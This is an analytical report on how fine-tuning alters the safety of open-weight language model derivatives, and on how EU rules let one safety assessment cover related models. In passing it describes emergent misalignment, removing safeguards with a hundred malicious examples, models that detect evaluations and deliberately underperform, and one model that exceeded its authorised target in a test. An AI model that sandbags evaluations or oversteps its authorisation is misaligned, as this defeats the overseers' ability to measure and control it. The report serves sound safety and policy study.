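Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They used two popular sets of general questions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, in versions that leave out anything related to safety and contain 14,624 examples each. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Each run made five passes through the data and saved a checkpoint after each pass, which gave 100 checkpoints in total. A follow-up experiment added another 50.

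The safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests in 44 categories ranging from terrorism and fraud to insults and amateur legal advice. A language model trained on human verdicts judged whether each answer gave substantial help.

Fine-tuning substantially raised the harmful-answer rate for both models and both datasets. The size of the increase depended partly on chance during training. In the most extreme case, five copies of the Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs with identical settings had rates from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of that gap comes from randomness in how the models chose their words during the test. But with 440 requests, that randomness alone would produce an average gap of less than 5 percentage points among five equally safe models, about half of what Fraser and colleagues found.

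This was the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch. Still, a developer who repeats a published recipe exactly can get a model whose rate differs from the published one by several points. Run-time settings can also affect the rate. The fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more harmful requests on average when they answered with some randomness than when they always picked the most likely word, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference.

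The one commercial model in the study, GPT-4o-mini, did not show this rise. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's website, and the resulting models were safer on average than the original, though their scores varied a lot. OpenAI's log shows that the company checked each new model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer, and the researchers suspect that it used other safeguards too. Results for open models may therefore be weak evidence about a family whose developer supervises the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions fulfilled few harmful requests, but when they did, the text could be worse than before. One version wrote a death threat, which the original never did in the tests.

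### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning might weaken refusals because the process itself disturbs the weights, whatever the data, or because the model learns something from the new examples that conflicts with its safety training.

To separate these explanations, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the answers with ones Llama-3.2-1B had written. They then fine-tuned that model on the new data using the same procedure. It gave harmful answers much less often than it had after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning, but by the end of training it was slightly less safe than at the start.

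Fine-tuning alone therefore does little damage, and most of the damage comes from the unfamiliar answers. The experiment can't show whether their content or their style is responsible, because a model's own answers are familiar in both respects. Earlier research cited by Fraser and colleagues suggests that style matters, since it found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical notation did the most harm. The experiment also covers only one model, which has about a billion weights.

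Anyone trying to predict the safety of an untested derivative would therefore want to know what data it was trained on. Many makers don't publish that, and the evidence below suggests that a short published label such as "programming" is not enough for a prediction.

### How far ten derivatives moved from their bases

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten specialised fine-tunes with the ten models they came from, using 1,000 jailbreak prompts. An answer counted as harmful if a judge model classified it as unsafe and it contained no explicit refusal. The rates of harmful answers are high throughout because jailbreaks are hard to resist.

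| Base model | Purpose of the fine-tune | Base | Fine-tune | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Russian | 40.5% | 32.1% | −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Financial reasoning | 69.4% | 72.2% | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Japanese | 22.0% | 26.3% | +4.3 |
| Gemma 7B | Korean | 34.0% | 38.6% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.1% | 70.7% | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Maths | 50.9% | 61.1% | +10.2 |
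| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical consultation | 54.2% | 64.7% | +10.5 |
| Phi-4 | Clinical medicine | 25.2% | 39.9% | +14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Role play | 58.1% | 74.7% | +16.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning and science, in Chinese | 25.7% | 58.0% | +32.3 |
| Average | | 44.5% | 53.8% | +9.3 |

The average rise of 9.3 points describes most rows poorly. One derivative became safer, while another's rate more than doubled. The role-play model had the highest rate, at 74.7%.

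Across the ten pairs, the base model's rate and its derivative's rate have a correlation of 0.82, so a derivative of an easily jailbroken model will probably be easy to jailbreak too. But this mostly helps with choosing between base models, because bases with similar rates can have derivatives with different ones. The rates for Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini were within a point of each other, while those for their derivatives were 18 points apart.

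The ten changes have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If changes follow a normal distribution and these ten are typical, the next derivative's change has a 95% chance of being between about −16 and +35 points. Someone who knows only that a base model answers 40% of these prompts could then expect a new derivative to answer probably between 24% and 75%.

### Do siblings predict better than the base?

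An evaluator might do better by averaging the scores of a few derivatives of the same base. Behrouzi and colleagues tested only one derivative per base, so settling this requires other data, such as the baseline measurements in *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), which include four derivatives of each of five base models.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on 9,000 examples of a simple task: sorting news by topic, judging whether a text is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or answering yes-or-no questions. The table gives each model's harmful-answer rate, averaged over three benchmarks.

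| Base model | Before fine-tuning | News topics | Positive or negative | Sentence pairs | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 43.1% | 49.2% | 36.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 60.0% | 50.6% | 47.4% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.2% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 20.2% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 44.8% | 34.1% |

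The average rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. The fine-tuned versions range from 20% to 60%, and the worst is the news-sorting version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Three of the 20 improved on their base model, none by more than 3 points.

An evaluator who predicts each derivative's rate from its base is off by 8.3 points on average. Using the mean of the derivative's three siblings instead reduces the average error to 5.3 points. Testing some derivatives is therefore more informative than testing the base alone, at least when one team made them all with the same method. Derivatives from unrelated makers would probably differ more.

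Even so, one model's rate can be far from the average of its siblings. The other three derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B average 38%, but the one that classifies texts as positive or negative has a rate of 53%, even though that task sounds no more dangerous than sorting news.

### An average change close to zero

A much larger experiment found almost no average effect. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on two collections of carefully filtered conversations, producing 264 derivatives, and tested each on 330 harmful instructions. Across the 235 derivatives they analysed, the share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 points, a statistically insignificant change.

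The average hides large differences between training methods. Of the four methods, LoRA and IA³ train adapters inside the model's layers, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the layers unchanged and learn an artificial prefix that is added to every prompt. Safety tended to rise slightly with LoRA and IA³ and to fall with Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning. The changes had a standard deviation of 3.1 points for IA³ and 10.9 for P-Tuning.

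Changes in safety score also varied more for some base models than others, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points for derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B and 14.8 for those of Mistral-7B. If the Mistral changes formed a bell curve around zero, about one derivative in six would lose 15 points or more, and the average would not show these losses.

The results for Mistral-7B also show how hard it is to generalize from one study to another. LoRA training made the model less safe every time in Fraser and colleagues' experiments, but often made it safer in Taraghi and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different training data, requests and judges, any of which could explain the difference. Mistral-7B also gave safe answers to only 55% of the instructions before fine-tuning, compared with 94% for Llama-3-8B, so it had more room to improve.

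The published statistics leave out 29 derivatives. Ten failed to run properly, and Taraghi and colleagues removed another 19 because their general usefulness had collapsed, by as much as 85%. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how fine-tuning affects safety, since a model that can't hold a conversation has no meaningful safety score. But a claim about every derivative of a base model also covers the broken ones.

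### What a fine-tune's description reveals

Research teams made the derivatives in the last two studies, but Han and Takahashi tested ones that other people had already put online. How they chose them limits what we can conclude from their results. They used a keyword filter to remove about half of the 2,688 tagged derivatives mentioned earlier. A language model then checked whether each remaining model's page described its task, training method, data and safety. The researchers reviewed the best-documented models by hand and picked a varied set, including some that their developers had deliberately made unsafe.

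That left 11 outside fine-tunes of two small models. Because the selection was not random, the zero-failure bound does not apply, and the average may differ from the average of all 2,688. The direction of the bias is unclear because makers who document their work may be more careful than most, but the deliberately unsafe models bias the average in the opposite direction.

The seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 3.1 safety points on a 100-point scale that combines five benchmarks. The worst lost 14.2 points, and the best, a version from the Russian-language Vikhr project, gained 6.2. Han and Takahashi report a mean loss of 4.9 points because they also count Meta's own earlier checkpoint. The only derivative that improved in the table of ten above is also a Vikhr version of Llama-3.2-1B, so two separate teams have found that this kind of fine-tuning can make a model safer.

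The four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B gained 0.7 points on average, but this is the mean of very different results.

| Fine-tune | Base | Purpose | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen3-1.7B | Calling other software | +18.5 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Checking content against rules | +0.5 |
| Abliterated | Llama-3.2-1B | Removing refusals | −1.9 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen3-1.7B | Training on harmful data | −2.7 |
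| Sushi-Coder | Qwen3-1.7B | Programming | −13.5 |

The programming model's safety score fell five times as much as that of the model trained on harmful data, yet a buyer who went by the descriptions would have thought it safe and avoided the third and fourth models. The purpose of a fine-tune doesn't predict the direction of the change either. Two Llama fine-tunes for calling other software lost 1.1 and 5.7 points, while the Qwen fine-tune for the same purpose gained 18.5.

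A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, and the model with that gain refused harmless requests much more often than its base did. Its score for accepting them fell by 29.7 points.

Han and Takahashi also looked inside the models for a warning sign that would take less work to check than a safety test. They compared the direction in each derivative's internal activity that is linked to refusing with the same direction in its base model. On a scale where 1 means that the direction is unchanged, the Llama versions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. This measure was only weakly related to how much a model had deteriorated, so it could not replace a safety test. In Sushi-Coder, for example, the direction had hardly moved, yet the model lost almost 14 points on average across safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability.

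### When the test decides the answer

All these comparisons depend on the tests measuring safety in roughly the same way. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, which is partly by the same team as the seed experiment, shows that the choice of test can change the sign of the result.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, using four combinations of adapter settings and five epochs each. They tested every checkpoint on 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmark sets. For the four datasets whose answers a computer can check, they also measured how well each model had learned its task. The table gives the harmful-answer rate of the checkpoint that did best on the task, since a developer would most likely use that one.

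| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (initial model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| Maths problems with worked solutions | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| School science, one-letter answers | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

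The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in the other five. Qwen3-4B had a rate of 27%, and its derivatives ranged from 5% to 49%.

The two highest figures are probably misleading. The researchers read answers from Qwen models that had trained on questions with one-letter answers, and found that the models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter as well. Llama Guard 3, the judge model, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The models had lost the ability to write normal answers, which the judge wrongly scored as a loss of safety.

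The same error may have inflated some of the rates that Wang and colleagues reported, because their four tasks also call for very short answers. A second judge also found an increase in harmful answers for Qwen2.5-7B, from 56 before fine-tuning to 80 afterwards. But those 80 were out of 2,400 answers, a rate of about 3%, whereas the main judge's average for the same four derivatives was 43%. A regulator with a 5% limit would pass or fail them depending on which judge it used.

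Whether a fine-tuned model appears safer than the initial model can also depend on the requests used to test it. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than before on SORRY-Bench, but more often than before on a set of 500 requests that the researchers had selected as clearly harmful. Llama Guard judged the answers in both tests.

Base models also change rank from one set of prompts to another. On the jailbreak prompts that Behrouzi and colleagues used for their main comparison, Phi-4-mini answered 25.7% and Qwen2.5-14B answered 58.1%. On a second jailbreak set, Phi-4-mini answered 48.6% and Qwen2.5-14B answered 26.7%. The average for all ten base models was 44.5% on the first set and 38.7% on the second, and it fell to 17.0% when the researchers switched to another judge.

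Judges disagree partly because they measure different things. Some score whether the model complied, and others whether the answer was harmful. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user wanted insults for a relative. The fine-tuned Llama model replied with a bland remark about the economy, the fine-tuned Mistral model produced a string of abuse, and the judge counted both as compliance. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca, its compliance rate generally rose between the first epoch and the fifth, while its rate of harmful answers fell.

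*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* ends by proposing a way to make such studies comparable. Researchers would pick a task with a measurable goal, choose the training settings that do best at it, and then test the safety of the resulting model. They would also report how coherent the model's answers are, for example by measuring how well another language model predicts the text. If a model has learned to answer only with option letters, they could rewrite the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions.

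This would remove arbitrary choices about which checkpoint to test and would catch the single-letter problem, but it would not settle which benchmark or judge to trust. It also focuses on the version a sensible developer would release, while a claim about every member of the family must also cover the versions that careless or malicious people release.

### Outliers from a small change of data

Training a model on a narrow task can sometimes change its behaviour far outside that task, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Fraser and colleagues describe the 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the term. Betley's team fine-tuned a language model to write computer code with security flaws. The model then also gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming.

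A fine-tune that is less safe than its base can look ordinary, which is a problem for anyone judging the family by its average. Two fine-tunes of the same base might both be trained on thousands of programming exercises in the same format, one with sound solutions and the other with solutions that contain security holes. Both model pages would list "programming". Testing the base and the first fine-tune would not reveal the problem with the second, and the second's maker might not know about the flaws either.

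People can also produce outliers on purpose with very little data. In one study that Fraser and colleagues review, researchers removed a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples while preserving its other abilities. Researchers in another study did the same to GPT-4 with 340 examples. In a third, fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe test instructions that Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights refused from 100% to about 1%. Member E of the invented five-member family was a mild case by comparison, with a rate of 9%.

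Testing a random sample is a weak defence against members like these, because even if 59 sampled derivatives all pass, 5% of the family could still be bad. A developer can learn more about how bad a derivative could be by deliberately training a harmful one.

### Which claims survive fine-tuning

An evaluator can make a limited claim about a family's average by measuring the change in safety across a defined group of derivatives. On average, safety usually declines. In the studies that report an average, the change ranged from a slight improvement to a rise of about 9 points in the harmful-answer rate. Each result is specific to the benchmark and judge used, and it can't be transferred to derivatives made with other data or methods.

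A base model's good safety score does not mean that every model fine-tuned from it is also safe. Nearly every study that reports individual results includes at least one derivative that is much less safe than its base, and anyone with open weights and a few hundred harmful examples can make another. Good scores for the base model, or for any number of its existing derivatives, do not prevent this.

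The scores of a fine-tuned model's base and siblings can provide a first guess at its safety. Suppose a hospital is considering a new medical fine-tune. The two medical models that Behrouzi and colleagues tested were 10.5 and 14.7 points worse than their bases, so the hospital has reason to expect some loss of safety. But the plausible range runs from clearly better than the base to 35 points worse. The hospital has to test the model to find out where it falls in that range, using requests and a judge suited to how the model will be used.

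Most of these results come from models with between 1 and 15 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 shows that size alone doesn't protect a model from deliberate tampering. The effect of harmless fine-tuning on the largest models is much less certain, and the only commercial model in these experiments changed in the opposite direction from the small open ones.

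## When developers and regulators let one assessment cover several models

Companies release new models and versions too quickly to assess each one in full, so developers and regulators often let one assessment cover several. Usually, a developer compares a new model with one it has already assessed, or tests the family member it expects to be most dangerous and treats the result as an upper limit for the rest. Averaging scores across the family is less common.

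The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do a wide range of tasks) contains a detailed rule of the first kind. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Meta and Alibaba, whose Llama and Qwen models supplied much of the evidence on fine-tuning above, are not on the Commission's list, so they would have to show compliance in some other way.

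### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory identifies the risks, tests the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Some of these duties do not apply if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must establish this separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

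Appendix 2.2 of the Safety and Security chapter sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. After looking for risks in the new model, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the harm than with the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. These benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
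3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

For the second and third conditions, the developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin to cover uncertainty, including measurement error.

A reference model must either have passed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared on 10 July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the model, as it is presumed to for its own models, and have no reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore be a "safe reference model" without having gone through the code's assessment. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to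 find another or complete the work it skipped.

| Normal duty | With the status |
|---|---|
| Update the report on its most capable models at least every six months | Not required if the status holds for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where needed | Not required if all its models have the status |
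| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access once the model is on the market | Not required for that risk |

The developer still has to send the AI Office a report that justifies the status, and update it if the model or its use changes materially. The developer also has to report serious incidents.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the purpose of sharing an assessment with the example of a developer that trains models like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them.

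### How much the comparison proves

The status supports a claim about a named member of the family, that it is no riskier than the reference model. Because the new model itself undergoes some tests, the evidence for this claim is better than a prediction from related models. But the chapter doesn't quantify "negligible", and an equivalence claim means little without a margin declared in advance.

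Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that the new model is less than 2 points better than the reference on a benchmark. Only an increase matters, so a single one-sided test is enough. At the 12% churn typical of compressed copies, a new model that is exactly as good as the reference has an 80% chance of passing with about 1,850 items. But the condition covers all relevant benchmarks, and with ten of that length, the chance of passing every one falls to about 11%. If the developer simply compared raw scores, the new model would score no higher than the reference on all ten only about one time in a thousand.

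A developer could avoid this problem by reading "within a negligible margin of error" as "not significantly higher", but then shorter tests would make the status easier to get. On a 100-item benchmark with the same churn, a model that is truly 5 points better would show no significant increase more than half the time. The required safety margin should rule out this reading. A benchmark on which both models score near the maximum also can't establish that they are similarly capable, because the new model could be far more capable and still tie.

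The second condition also compares only capabilities. The third covers propensities and safeguards, but only *known* differences in them. Kaya found that some compressed copies comply with harmful requests significantly more often than the original. A developer that had measured only capabilities would not know of such a difference.

The chapter also does not expressly stop a model with the status from becoming the reference for a later one. If this is allowed, and each new model may score 1 point higher than the last, the tenth new model could score 10 points higher than the model that received the full assessment. Comparing every new model with the original reference would prevent this drift.

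The chapter in effect treats a single "model" as a small family, since one model can have versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A risk assessment has to cover the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, the same ones with few or no safeguards, and those that people use widely. The similarly-safe rule, however, compares single versions. This is sensible because a comparison made without certain tools is weak evidence about a version that has them. For example, a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

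### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

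The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

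The duties that similarly-safe status removes include external evaluation and access for outside evaluators, so a company that relied on the status may have had to defend that choice in its reply. The Commission has not named the recipients. In October it was still reviewing replies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request alone does not establish a breach. No public decision seems to have settled how wide a "negligible" margin can be, or what counts as a "material" increase in risk.

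The Commission may soon be able to check such claims itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German outlet Heise, says the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The rule could also change, because the AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

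The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a separate rule for modified models. Anyone who modifies a model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

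Someone who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields, a law firm, gives the threshold as a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOPs for other general-purpose models.

The threshold applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. Freshfields describes it as a test for the "downstream modifier", and another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), explains that the original developer's later changes are part of the same model's life cycle and never create a new model. The original assessment therefore covers a developer's own fine-tune, although a developer that follows the code must update its report if the change is material.

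The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification affects safety. By the usual estimate, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, or enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples. If each example has 500 tokens, one pass through them takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 50,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, one hundred-millionth of the threshold.

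The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that most people who adapt a model would not become providers. The FAQ also describes the guidelines as non-binding and says that each case needs its own assessment, so the Commission might treat a small but dangerous modification differently. Still, nearly all the fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies on Hugging Face fall below the threshold. Their makers do not have to assess them as providers under the guidelines, but this exemption is not evidence that the modified models are as safe as their base models.

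Even above the threshold, a modifier normally has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes an exception for models with systemic risk, whose modifiers take on all the systemic-risk duties.

### One system card for several models

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. One card can cover two models without applying either model's results to the other. Anthropic published a joint card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, but it released Opus 4, the more capable model, under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 under the ASL-2 standard.

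Anthropic relied more directly on an earlier assessment when it released Claude Opus 4.1 that August. Its policy at the time called for a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed that way. That meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) in areas relevant to risk, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.1 met neither condition. It ran safety tests anyway and kept the ASL-3 safeguards.

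If Anthropic was wrong to treat Opus 4.1 like its predecessor, the new model still had the stricter safeguards. A developer has no such protection if it carries over a finding that a model needs no special safeguards. A trigger based on capability could also miss a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but refuses fewer harmful requests. This is a good reason to run the safety tests even when the policy doesn't call for them.

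The EU code similarly lets a developer write one report for several models if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others. The report must describe each version on the market, how the versions differ in risks and safeguards, and how their test scores compare. Readers can then see which version each result comes from, the minimum they need to judge a claim about any one version.

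### Testing the most dangerous member

Testing the riskiest member of a family can show that every member stays within a limit. If no member is riskier than model W, and W's risk is acceptable, then every member's risk is acceptable. An average score can't show this, and neither can a random sample of 299 members that all pass. But this reasoning holds only if W really is the riskiest member.

A highly capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one without them, so assessing only the most capable model in a family may miss the most dangerous one. The table shows three invented models from one family. The last column assumes that the developer has switched off each model's refusals.

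| Member | Complies with harmful requests | Answers that would really help, if it complies | Requests that get real help | The same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5% | 60% | 3% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| Small | 60% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

Testing the large model as released would suggest a limit of 3%, which is wrong for the medium one. Testing the large model without refusals gives 60%, and neither of the other models can exceed that, with or without safeguards. This is why developers test "helpful-only" versions, which they train to follow instructions without refusing. The Safety and Security chapter follows the same logic in requiring that evaluation teams get adequate access, including, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and that their methods at least match the skills of people who might misuse the model.

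The drawback is a very loose bound. No model in this family gives real help with more than 12% of harmful requests, but the worst-case figure is 60%. If 60% is acceptable, the developer has covered the whole family with one test. If it isn't, each model's safety depends on its own safeguards, and the developer has to test those separately for each model.

Developers of open-weight models have a stronger reason to test this way, because anyone can remove the safeguards after release. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The copy still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the company's "High" risk level in either area, and was only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology.

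This supports a claim about derivatives that did not yet exist, which neither sampling nor averaging can do. But the claim holds only as long as nobody outside OpenAI can do better than its team did. New training methods, better tools or more reasoning time could later raise the maximum capability a derivative can reach, and OpenAI can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

### Does risk follow capability?

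Worst-case testing assumes that the member that scores highest on capability tests is also the most capable of the harm in question. Ruan and colleagues found that capabilities tend to rise together, which gives this assumption some support. A model that can't find flaws in software can't be much help to someone who wants to exploit them, even if it never refuses a request.

Specialised derivatives are the main exception, like the obscure Llama fine-tune that easily beat the best official version in maths. Someone could fine-tune a model to a similar lead in a skill that matters for cyberattacks, and testing the official version would then not give an upper bound on what the family can do. The developer has to train a model for the dangerous skill, as OpenAI did, rather than assume that the strongest general model is also the strongest at that skill.

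A model's capability does not reliably predict how readily it complies with harmful requests. Even before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers far more often than the larger Qwen3-8B. Switching off refusals addresses this problem when assessing misuse, because it brings every model's compliance close to the maximum.

Testing only the most capable model in a family doesn't show whether the weaker ones will cause harm that nobody asked for. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers can remove a model's refusals, but they have no equivalent way to maximise its tendency to exceed its instructions.

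The EU code reflects both sides of the argument. It requires developers to define risk levels by capability and makes propensity optional, but it lists the two as separate sources of risk.

### How US rules certify a family of engines

Engine regulators have used worst-case testing for decades. Under US emission rules, a manufacturer groups its engines into families that it expects to have similar emissions throughout their useful life, based on features such as the fuel, the arrangement of the cylinders and the exhaust treatment. It then tests one or a few engines from each family, and the certificate covers the whole family. For heavy-duty diesel engines, the manufacturer tests the configuration that injects the most fuel per cylinder in each cycle at maximum torque, unless engineering judgement suggests that another is more likely to exceed the limit.

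An engine that burns more fuel per cycle can be expected, for physical reasons, to produce more emissions. No feature of a language model predicts how often it gives harmful answers nearly as well as fuel use predicts emissions. Even when the base model's rate is known, the rates of models derived from it can vary widely, as the evidence on fine-tuning showed.

The engine rules also back up the worst-case choice with further tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can have engines tested as they leave the production line, and it requires manufacturers to test some heavy-duty engines in customers' trucks with portable equipment. A manufacturer normally starts with five trucks per engine family. Five passes are weak evidence on their own, because the zero-failure bound still allows up to 45% of the family to be bad. They make more sense as a check on a prediction the manufacturer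 already has physical reasons to believe. If a substantial number of properly maintained engines break the limit, the EPA can order a recall.

| Engine rules | Closest counterpart in the EU's rules for advanced models |
|---|---|
| Grouping engines by physical features | One report for related models, or the similarly-safe comparison |
| Testing the engine most likely to exceed the limit | Testing the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards |
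| Testing engines in customers' trucks | Monitoring models after release, with access for outside evaluators |
| Recall | Commission powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Ban on disabling emission controls | No general counterpart for small modifications |

The EU code differs most in the third row. In-use tests let the EPA find out whether engines that were not part of the certification test also meet the limit. The code waives outside evaluators' access for models with similarly-safe status, although judgments of these models' safety depend most on a comparison. Developers still have to monitor them, and the AI Office met signatories in July 2026 to discuss how information from real use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

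Checks by outsiders matter because a product can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. University researchers had already measured much higher emissions on the road. Language models raise a similar concern, and the code requires developers to minimise the risk that a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Underperformance would make the reference model's score understate its capability, and could make a new model wrongly appear similarly safe.

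Recall works less well for open models than for engines. The Commission said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, it can only stop distributing them, and every copy already downloaded will keep working.

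US law also prohibits people from disabling an engine's emission controls, however little work it takes. The EU's threshold instead depends on how much compute the modification uses, so someone who removes an open model's safeguards by training it on a hundred examples would not normally become its provider.
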